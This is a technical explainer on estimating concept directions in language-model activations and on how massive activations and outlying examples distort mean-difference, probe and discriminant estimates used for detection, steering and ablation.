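# Estimating Concept Directions in Language Models When Activations Contain Outliers

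## What a concept direction is and how it is used

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that researchers take to represent a concept, such as the truth of a statement or the positive tone of a review. They estimate it from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on example texts with and without the concept. Researchers can use the vector to detect the concept in new text. Adding it to the model's activations, or removing it from them, can also change what the model writes. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers on such methods, most of them from a single year.

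### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each token starts out as a vector, its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes an output and adds it to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running sum as the residual stream. At one token, after layer $\ell$, it equals

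$$h_\ell = e + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} o_k ,$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $o_k$ the output of layer $k$. The vector $h_\ell$ is the activation at that token and layer. It has a few hundred coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Elhage and colleagues argue that individual coordinates have no special status because the layers communicate through sums and linear maps, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A concept therefore doesn't need its own coordinate and could equally be represented by a direction that mixes thousands of them. Trained models depart from this picture because a few coordinates take values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size (massive activations).

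The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than the transformer. In 2013 researchers found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests that many word pairs share one gender direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which models represent all features as directions, from a weak one that covers only some. The days of the week are a counterexample to the strong version, because they lie on a circle in the activation spaces of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. How well a direction fits also depends on how the concept is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers separated black from white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%. *Understanding Unreliability of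 Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers but still finds linear approximations useful for many concepts. A concept direction is thus an approximation that needs testing for each concept, model and layer.

Sentiment is one of the better-supported cases. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) generated short film reviews by filling a template's adjective and verb slots with either positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or negative ones ("horrible", "hated"). They estimated a direction from the activations at the adjectives. On ordinary web text, words at one extreme of that direction were mostly positive and words at the other mostly negative, with neutral words in between.

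### Three ways to estimate the direction

Suppose each review has a label, $y=1$ for positive and $y=0$ for negative, and an activation $h$. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average activations of the two classes. The simplest estimate is the mean difference,

$$d_{\text{mean}} = \mu_1 - \mu_0 .$$

The direction points from the centre of the negative reviews to the centre of the positive ones and does not depend on how widely the reviews scatter around those centres.

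A second estimate comes from a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activation. The usual choice is logistic regression,

$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}} ,$$

which chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to give the correct labels high probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The concept direction is then $w$, scaled to length one. Activations often have more coordinates than there are training examples, so some flat boundary will typically separate the classes perfectly. In that case, as the penalty shrinks, the solution tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, and the examples nearest the boundary determine its direction. The mean difference, by contrast, gives every example in a class the same weight.

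The third estimate, the discriminant direction, corrects the mean difference for the scatter within each class:

$$d_{\text{disc}} = \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0), \qquad \Sigma_W = (1-\pi)\,\Sigma_0 + \pi\,\Sigma_1 .$$

Here $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, $\pi$ is the share of positive examples, and $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that this direction maximizes the ratio of the scores' between-class variance to their within-class variance.

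Two examples show what the correction does. Suppose positive reviews exceed negative ones by 1 on average on each of two uncorrelated coordinates, and the within-class variance is 1 on the first and 100 on the second. The mean difference is $(1, 1)$, but the discriminant direction is $(1, 0.01)$ because the second coordinate is too noisy to help much in separating the classes. Now suppose the classes differ only on the first coordinate, both variances are 1, and the coordinates have a correlation of 0.5. The mean difference is $(1, 0)$, but the discriminant direction is proportional to $(1, -0.5)$. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, but subtracting half of it cancels some of the noise in the first. This reduces the variance of the score within each class from 1 to 0.75 while keeping the gap between the class averages at 1.

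Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression recovers the discriminant direction, given unlimited data, when both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse, so researchers add a small constant to its diagonal (a ridge adjustment) before inverting it.

A fourth option is to take the activation differences between pairs of contrasting texts and use their first principal component, the line along which the differences vary most. This assumes that the concept is the main source of variation in the differences. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, point out that the method would fail if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, because the differences would have no variance and the component would be undefined.

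On clean data, the choice of estimator may hardly matter. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the mean difference and the logistic-regression direction for sentiment, and 0.95 between the mean difference and the first principal component of the activations. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and a random direction scored below 0.01. But the inputs were single adjectives in a fixed template, which gives the estimators little reason to produce different directions.

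### Choices made before estimation

The researcher first has to choose a layer. Many papers compute a direction at every layer and keep the one that performs best. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) did this for detection in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and 20 for recognizing high-stakes situations. Sadeghi and Becker instead fixed the layer in advance, about 44% of the way through each model, and checked afterwards that no other layer detected the concepts much better.

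Every text also has many tokens, each with its own activation. Researchers usually take the activation of the last token, which can draw on everything before it, or average over several tokens. The better choice depends on the concept. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final word, so averaging diluted the signal and the last token worked better. For high-stakes conversations, the evidence was spread over the whole text and averaging worked better. The choice of which tokens to average also matters. In their high-stakes training data, formatting tokens identical in both classes made up 53% of a typical text, so Bajwa and Poesio excluded them. An average over all tokens would also include the first token and the delimiters, where massive activations usually occur.

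The last choice concerns the examples. Positive and negative reviews from a website may differ in product, length and vocabulary as well as in sentiment, and any such difference between the groups ends up in the estimate. Matched pairs reduce the problem. The two texts of a pair differ only in whether the concept is present, as in a review that calls a film "great" and a copy that calls it "terrible". If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations of pair $i$, the mean difference is

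$$d_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right),$$

and whatever the two texts contribute equally to their activations cancels in the subtraction. The arithmetic is the same as subtracting one class average from the other. Pairing helps because it puts the same films, lengths and phrasings into both classes.

*Activation addition*, an early steering method described in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), needed just one pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answers, so the prompts differ by a single token. If the desired answer is always "A", the difference still contains the letter along with the behaviour, so Wehner and colleagues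 advise randomizing the order of the answers. Bajwa and Poesio had a similar problem with deception. Their pairs contain the same true fact after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and they used only the activations on the fact because the instruction itself reveals the label.

### Scoring, steering and ablation

To detect a concept, one takes the dot product of the direction $d$ with a new activation,

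$$s(h) = d \cdot h ,$$

and reads a higher score as more of the concept. A threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no answer.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha d .$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the activation towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away. All later layers then compute from the altered activation. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the opening of an enthusiastic film review and added the sentiment direction with increasingly negative values of $\alpha$. The continuations became more negative in sentiment but stayed broadly coherent. A direction can be computed from activations at one token and added at another, and the notation in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) distinguishes the two tokens. Papers also differ in where they add vectors. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate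 and conquer*, add a separate vector at every layer and every token.

Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, by orthogonal projection:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot d}{d \cdot d}\, d .$$

After ablation, $d \cdot h' = 0$ for every text, so a probe along $d$ gives them all the same score. Tigges and colleagues tested this on film reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly. Ablating a sentiment direction at every token and layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating random directions changed the results by less than 1%. They had trained the sentiment direction to change the model's output, so the result shows how much one direction can matter for sentiment, but not how much effect ablating a mean-difference or probe direction would have.

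The length of $d$ matters only for steering. Doubling it doubles the change steering makes to the activation, but doesn't affect the ranking of scores or the result of ablation. Researchers who compare steering directions therefore put them on a common scale. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that adding it once gives the average false statement the same score as the average true one. Sadeghi and Becker use directions of length one and make the change proportional to the length of the activation.

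### How researchers judge a direction

The standard measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If one text that contains the concept and one that lacks it are drawn at random, AUROC is the chance that the first gets the higher score:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\left(d\cdot h^+ > d\cdot h^-\right),$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ now come from independently drawn examples and a tie counts as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. Only the order of the scores counts. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it to accuracy for that reason, since accuracy requires a threshold, and no single threshold suits different estimators or different kinds of text.

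High AUROC does not establish that the model uses the direction, because information can be readable along a direction that has almost no influence on the output. For example, in *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted an unpenalized linear regression to predict people's birth years from activations in Llama-2-7B. The regression direction had the lowest prediction error of the directions they compared, measured on the data it was fitted to. They then took the activation for one person and replaced its component along this direction with that of a person born in another decade. This moved the model's answers no closer to the other person's decade than no intervention did.

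Causal tests measure that influence. One kind looks at the change in output probabilities. Marks and Tegmark show a model a statement, ask whether it is true, and record the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Let $PD^+$ and $PD^-$ be the averages of this difference for true and false statements, and $PD^-_*$ the average for false statements under steering. The normalized indirect effect is

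$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-} .$$

A value of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and a value of 1 means the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones. Strong enough steering disturbs almost any model, so Sadeghi and Becker also measure side effects. They calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences with and without steering, which is zero when the two distributions are identical, and compare directions only at equal divergence.

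In the other kind of causal test, the model writes freely under steering, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the text for the target behaviour and for coherence. The two kinds of test can give different results. When Bajwa and Poesio steered with the mean difference for high stakes on real conversations, the normalized effect on the model's yes-or-no answers reached 1.34, but the judged behaviour in the text it wrote rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. They did not validate the judge against human raters, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a change in how a model classifies a text is weaker evidence than a change in what it writes.

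How well a direction detects a concept and what causal effect it has can also depend on the examples used to estimate it. Out-of-distribution tests use texts that differ from the training data in topic, format or source, because a direction may capture something that merely accompanies the concept in training. For example, in sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", the true ones tend to pair closely associated names. Adding "not" reverses the truth value but leaves the association in place. Marks and Tegmark therefore estimate directions on one kind of statement and test them on others, including negations and Spanish–English translations. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes scored between 0.95 and 1.00 AUROC on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, but the best reached only 0.71 on role-played lies.

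A few extreme values can distort all three basic estimators. In an average over 100 examples, a single value 1,000 times the usual size shifts that coordinate of the mean by about ten times the usual size. Covariances involve squares and products of deviations, so one such value can dominate them. A mislabelled or unusual review near the boundary can change the direction a logistic probe finds. Estimators should therefore be compared on whether their directions still detect the concept, carry over to new kinds of text and change the model's output as intended when the activations contain outliers.

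## Extreme activation values and how they distort a direction

Researchers use "outlier" to mean three different things: a single extreme activation value, an activation coordinate whose values are unusually large across many inputs, and an unusual training example. Any of these can distort the estimate of a concept direction.

### Values, coordinates and examples

A massive activation is the value of a single coordinate at a single token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output. Such values are very rare. When LLaMA2-7B processed a short text, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in one layer's output were massive. They always occurred in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop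 or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occurred only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also had them at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of".

An outlier dimension is a coordinate with large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied a definition from earlier work, which requires a magnitude above 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. Ten coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B met it, and none of them had massive activations. Researchers often fail to distinguish the two. For example, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) credits the earlier work on outlier dimensions with discovering massive activations. Definitions based on variance make the two harder to separate, because a coordinate that is near zero at most tokens and 2,000 at a few has an enormous variance. These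 definitions don't establish whether outlier dimensions carry information about a concept.

An outlying example is a text, or a pair of texts, whose activation or activation difference as a whole lies far from the others. A wrong label or an odd topic can produce one even when no single coordinate is extreme. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes a case in Gemma 3 27B where a few pairs for one concept had activation differences about ten times longer than the rest and so dominated the average. Scaling every difference to length one before averaging raised that concept's steering score by 6.5 points. Scaling improved the scores for 12 of the 20 concepts tested and lowered none by more than one point. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B, the lengths varied less and did not predict where scaling would help, so the problem may be specific to certain models.

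### How large the values are

Most recent models still have massive activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 open models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts, and 20 met the 2024 thresholds. The table gives examples, but the ratios are only roughly comparable. For LLaMA2 and Mixtral, Sun, Chen and colleagues took the median over a layer's whole output. For the other models, Chen, Tian and colleagues took it over the token with the largest value.

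| Model | Largest value | Median | Ratio (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 13,000 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 3,200 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 24,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.1 | 5,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.4 | 280 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 | 7,200 |
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 |

The number of parameters does not explain the differences, since models of similar size differed by a factor of several thousand. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model family, architecture and stage of training matter more. The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary. Qwen2.5-1.5B does not meet them despite a value near 8,000, because the other coordinates at that token are large too. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos note in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) that small models show the same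 pattern at values below the thresholds. The effect on an estimated concept direction depends on how large the value is compared with the gap between the two classes.

One or two coordinates with extreme values can account for most of the variance in the activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest massive activations average about 2,557 and −1,507. Suppose one token in a hundred has them and both coordinates are near zero at all other tokens. Their variances are then about 64,700 and 22,500. If each of the model's other 4,094 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.5, those variances add up to about 1,020, so the two coordinates account for about 99% of the total. Because they become extreme at the same tokens in a nearly fixed ratio, a single principal component would capture almost all of their variance.

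The share of variance held by a few directions seems to depend heavily on the model and on which tokens the researcher samples. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) collected activations at individual words in sentences. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, just a few principal components accounted for 90% or even 95% of the variance. Variance was not this concentrated in Llama-3-8B, where the largest values were only about 30 to 40, compared with about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3-8B does have massive activations at the first token, but its tokenizer normally puts a special start token there, so a sample of ordinary words would probably miss them. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and the top five held about 19%.

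### How massive activations arise

Each transformer layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block lets a token take in information from earlier tokens, using weights that sum to one. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. Both blocks read a normalized copy of the residual stream and add their output to the stream itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace massive activations through these blocks in Llama and Qwen models, focusing on LLaMA2-7B.

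The process begins with the first token. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself, and the attention block reduces to the same linear map in every text. This map pushes the token's activation towards a "trigger" direction. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which leads to a similar result.

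An early feed-forward block then amplifies the token. In these models the block computes

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the normalized activation, the $W$s are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to its input when the input is large and positive, and close to zero when it is large and negative. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that for the affected tokens in LLaMA2-7B it hardly changes its input. The output is then a product of two linear functions of $x$, and for the coordinates that become extreme it is approximately

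$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2 .$$

Here $s$ is the unit-length trigger direction and $\lambda_k$ is the gain of coordinate $k$. If the component of $x$ along $s$ doubles, the output quadruples. Only a few coordinates have a large gain, and they share nearly the same trigger direction, so the same few coordinates become extreme together, in a nearly fixed ratio.

The residual stream carries the values forward. Later blocks add to it, but what they add to these coordinates is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the values already there. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the values by adding others of similar size and opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B the values appear in layer 2 of 32 and disappear in layer 31. They can therefore affect a concept direction estimated at almost any middle layer.

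Before each block, normalization rescales the activation. Leaving out learned weights, the usual form is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{D}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

where $D$ is the number of coordinates. A token in LLaMA2-7B with values of 2,557 and −1,507 has a length of about 2,968, and $\sqrt{D}$ is 64. After normalization the two values become about 55 and −32, while a typical coordinate of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.004. The next block receives almost the same vector whatever the token was. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, observed this stability in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's activation kept nearly the same direction across different texts and later layers.

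Massive activations lead to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Each attention head, one of the parallel units of an attention block, computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its token receives. Tokens with massive activations all have nearly the same key, and in many heads the queries match it better than they match ordinary keys. The attention weights must sum to one, so a head can put most of its attention on these tokens when no other token has useful information.

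Massive activations can create attention sinks, but sinks also form without them. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, adding a second normalization after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Their measure of sink prevalence fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Another variant had more sinks than the original model, even though its largest activation was only 153.

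### How general the account is

Papers from 2026 disagree about the amplification step. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined six models and found that SiLU left its input nearly unchanged in only one of them. They attribute massive activations to a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, which was 8.8 at the first token of a random text, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the block random vectors, swapping the largest value into coordinate 894 produced massive activations in the output, but swapping it into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not.

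Mao and colleagues also derive an output that grows with the square of its trigger, and a trigger direction lying almost along one coordinate would fit both accounts. But their result undermines the approximation behind the earlier derivation as a general explanation.

Shi and colleagues attribute a larger role to normalization. In one early layer of Qwen3-4B, the normalization step has unusually large learned weights at the first token's largest coordinates, so it enlarges the first token much more than the others. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further. They conclude that the feed-forward block creates the massive activation and that the normalization before it controls its size.

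Extreme values seem to be possible without the particular feed-forward design or a sudden jump. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks with single linear layers or extra attention blocks, the largest values still reached 688 and 637, respectively, but built up over several layers. Chen and colleagues found sharp jumps in Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss but more gradual growth in Gemma and Qwen3.5, often with a peak in the later layers. They consider both patterns compatible with amplification in a few early blocks. However, a late peak does not fit well with Shi and colleagues' claim that one layer creates massive activations in models of all families.

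The affected coordinates also differ between training runs. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds, and one version shared none of its three largest coordinates with another. Within a run, the coordinates settled early and were the same for unrelated texts. Researchers therefore have to check each trained model to find its extreme coordinates. The size of the values depends partly on weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks a model's weights. In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, training without it raised the largest value from 3,818 to 12,275.

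Researchers also disagree about whether models need massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy unchanged. The trained model therefore relies on these values, but as constants that do not depend on the text. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tested whether they arise because the residual stream has to hold both the model's working memory and its answer. Models with a separate channel for the answer developed the outlier in that channel too, though it was smaller. Vemula takes this as evidence that the outlier has a function. But the models had only 160 and 290 million parameters, and another change to the attention mechanism reduced the outlier about as much without making predictions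 noticeably worse.

Gating the output of attention heads sharply reduces extreme activation values. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A head with nothing useful to add can then output almost nothing without using an attention sink. In models with 15 billion parameters, gating reduced the largest activation value, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94, and the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The models also predicted text slightly better. Gating the value vectors instead, before the head combines them, reduced the largest activation to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token.

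Sun, Canziani and colleagues replicated the main result, reducing the largest activation value from 3,818 to about 200. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) could not reproduce the published effect in models with about one million parameters, but this is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. Models must be trained with gating, so it does not help a researcher who wants a concept direction from an existing model without it.

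### How extreme values enter the mean difference

Consider a single coordinate that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose it equals $M$ in a share $p_1$ of the positive examples and a share $p_0$ of the negative ones, and is zero otherwise. The class averages are $p_1M$ and $p_0M$, so the mean difference at that coordinate is

$$(p_1-p_0)\,M .$$

An extreme value cancels out of the difference between the classes, however large it is, if it occurs in every example or equally often in both classes. For example, the first token attends only to itself, so if both texts in a matched pair begin with the same token, its activation is identical in both and the difference at that position is exactly zero.

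Averaging over tokens can undo this cancellation if the texts differ in length. In a text of $T$ tokens, a massive activation $M$ at the first token adds $M/T$ to the average. With the LLaMA2-7B value of 2,557, this adds 64 for a 40-token text and 51 for a 50-token text. The difference of 13 is unrelated to the concept, but it is more than 60 times the median activation magnitude of 0.2.

Using only the last token can cause the same problem, for example when every text ends with a full stop. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop has massive activations, so the last token of a one-sentence text has them and the last token of a two-sentence text does not. If 60% of the positive texts and 50% of the negative ones have one sentence, the leak is $0.1 \times 2{,}557$, or about 256. Collecting more texts of the same kind won't remove it, because the rates really do differ.

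When the underlying rates are equal, the leak is zero on average but rarely zero in a particular sample. Let the value occur with probability $p$ in each of $n$ positive and $n$ negative examples, independently of one another. One example has variance $M^2p(1-p)$ at that coordinate, and the average of $n$ examples has variance $M^2p(1-p)/n$. Subtracting one class average from the other adds the two variances, so the standard error of the mean difference is

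$$M\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For $M=100$ and $p=0.1$, the error is 13.4 with $n=10$ examples per class. If the classes differ by 2 on the coordinate that represents the concept, the error is still as large as that difference at $n=450$. Reducing it to 0.2, a tenth of the difference, takes 45,000 examples per class, because cutting the error by a factor of ten requires a hundred times as much data.

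Matched pairs reduce the error to the extent that the extreme value occurs in both texts of a pair or in neither. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two occurrences, pairing multiplies the variance by $1-\rho$. The variance falls to zero when the value always occurs in both texts or in neither, and pairing doesn't help when the occurrences are unrelated.

The formula assumes $M$ is constant, but this is only approximately true. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation had a standard deviation of 141 across texts. Even if every example contained it, 100 unpaired examples per class would give a standard error of $141\sqrt{2/100}$, or about 20. For a coordinate of median size, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error would be 0.04.

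### A worked example

A small example with ten matched pairs shows how an extreme value distorts a direction. Each activation has two coordinates. The first represents the concept, and the second is irrelevant to it. The concept coordinate is 0 in five of the positive examples and 2 in the other five, and in each negative partner it is 2 lower. The second coordinate is 100 in one positive example and 0 in all other examples, positive and negative.

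| Number of pairs | Positive example | Negative partner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| 4 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 100) | (0, 0) |

The positive examples average $(1, 10)$ and the negative ones $(-1, 0)$, so the mean difference is

$$d_{\text{mean}} = (2, 10).$$

The correct direction is $(1, 0)$. The estimate is 79 degrees away from it, even though every pair shows the concept perfectly and only one of the 40 numbers is unusual. The first principal component of the ten differences is $(0, 1)$, which is even farther away, at 90 degrees. This is because the differences all equal 2 on the concept coordinate and vary only on the second coordinate.

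The second coordinate accounts for 96% of the squared length of the mean difference, although nine of the ten pairs don't differ on it at all. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that in real models, too, a few coordinates account for a disproportionate share of the squared length of the mean difference for refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. It interprets the largest coordinates as the ones that best separate the classes, and supports this by showing that steering with the smallest coordinates fails. That may be right for refusal, but a coordinate's size alone doesn't show that it separates the classes well, because an extreme value in a few examples can also produce a large average difference.

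The error does not lower the AUROC on the training examples. It is 0.875 for both $(1, 0)$ and the estimated direction $(2, 10)$, because the only example with a non-zero second coordinate is a positive one that already has the highest concept value. In new data, a negative example at $(0, 100)$ would score 1,000 along the estimated direction, while an ordinary positive at $(2, 0)$ would score 4. If a tenth of new examples in each class had the extreme value regardless of the concept, the AUROC of the estimated direction would fall to 0.81, while that of $(1, 0)$ would stay at 0.875.

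The distortion affects steering more. Scaled to length one, the estimated direction is about $(0.20, 0.98)$, so a push of length 1 moves the activation only 0.20 along the concept coordinate. Moving an activation by the full class gap of 2 takes a push of length 10.2, which also adds 10 to the irrelevant coordinate. In a real model, the next block normalizes the result, which shrinks the other coordinates more as the activation gets longer.

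Li and Subramani report a pattern that would fit this explanation. In models with a sharp mid-layer collapse, steering with the mean difference was less effective in the collapsed layers, although probes could still detect grammatical features such as tense there. They used a classifier, rather than the models' generated text, to measure the effect of steering, and they did not test whether extreme values had distorted the directions.

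Ablation goes wrong in two ways. Removing the correct direction would turn an ordinary positive example from $(2, 0)$ into $(0, 0)$. With the estimated direction, the result is

$$(2,0)-\frac{4}{104}\,(2,10) \approx (1.92, -0.38),$$

so 96% of the concept value remains. The extreme example changes far too much:

$$(2,100)-\frac{1004}{104}\,(2,10) \approx (-17.3, 3.5).$$

Ablating the estimated direction moves the activation's concept coordinate far outside the original range of −2 to 2. It also removes most of the extreme value, and in LLaMA2-7B, setting massive activations to zero was enough to ruin the model's performance. A drop in performance after such an ablation would therefore not show that the model needed the concept. A probe along the estimated direction would not reveal the problem either, because both altered activations score exactly zero on it.

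If exactly one negative example also had a value of 100, the second coordinate would average 10 in both classes, and the mean difference would be $(2, 0)$. But this balance depends on chance. If each of the 20 examples independently has a 10% chance of containing the extreme value, the two classes contain it equally often in only about 31% of samples. In the other 69%, the irrelevant second coordinate of the mean difference is at least 10 in magnitude, five times the concept gap of 2.

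## The case for the plain mean difference

Advocates of the plain mean difference argue that steering and ablation depend on how activations change when the concept changes. The mean difference estimates that change directly, while correcting it for covariance produces a direction suited to a different task. Advocates can therefore accept that other directions separate the training examples better.

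### Filters and patterns

The argument uses a distinction from brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) discusses which statistical methods allow conclusions about the brain processes behind a recording. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates. Weights that decode the function accurately can mislead the surgeon, because they may be large at a sensor that records only noise if subtracting that noise makes the other sensors easier to read.

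A filter is the set of weights that best recovers a signal from the measurements, and a pattern describes how the measurements change when the signal changes. For a concept in a language model, the discriminant direction is a filter. The pattern comes from the reverse regression, which predicts each coordinate of the activation from the label $y$. Its slopes are

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(h,y)}{\text{Var}(y)} = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\pi(1-\pi)} = \mu_1-\mu_0 ,$$

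so the pattern is exactly the mean difference.

The total covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how activations vary across all examples regardless of label, connects the two directions. It is the sum of the scatter within the classes and the scatter between them:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\, d_{\text{mean}}\, d_{\text{mean}}^\top .$$

Multiplying it by the discriminant direction $d_{\text{disc}} = \Sigma_W^{-1} d_{\text{mean}}$ gives

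$$\Sigma\, d_{\text{disc}} = \left[1+\pi(1-\pi)\, d_{\text{mean}}^\top \Sigma_W^{-1} d_{\text{mean}}\right] d_{\text{mean}} .$$

The bracketed term is positive, so the result points along the mean difference. For any weights $w$, each entry of $\Sigma w$ is the covariance of one coordinate with the score $w\cdot h$. Therefore, if we score texts with the discriminant direction, activations move along the mean difference as the score rises.

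In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, the mean difference is $(1, 0)$ and the discriminant direction is proportional to $(1, -0.5)$. The negative weight helps when computing a score because it cancels noise, but in steering it lowers the second coordinate, even though that coordinate has the same average in both classes. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, add that the next component to read the activation has its own weights, so its response to a change in the concept depends on how those weights align with the pattern, regardless of how well another filter detects the concept.

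Ablation gives a similar result. Removing $(1, -0.5)$ leaves class averages that differ by $(0.2, 0.4)$, so a new linear probe could recover the concept. Removing the mean difference makes the averages equal, and no linear probe can then do better than a constant guess. Nonlinear probes can still succeed, however. In one of Fel and colleagues' experiments on a vision model, a nonlinear probe detected a concept with an AUROC above 0.98 after an erasure method had equalized the class averages.

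All this assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data. Careful pairing makes that more plausible. For example, to estimate a direction for image backgrounds, Fel and colleagues showed each of 64 birds once on land and once on water.

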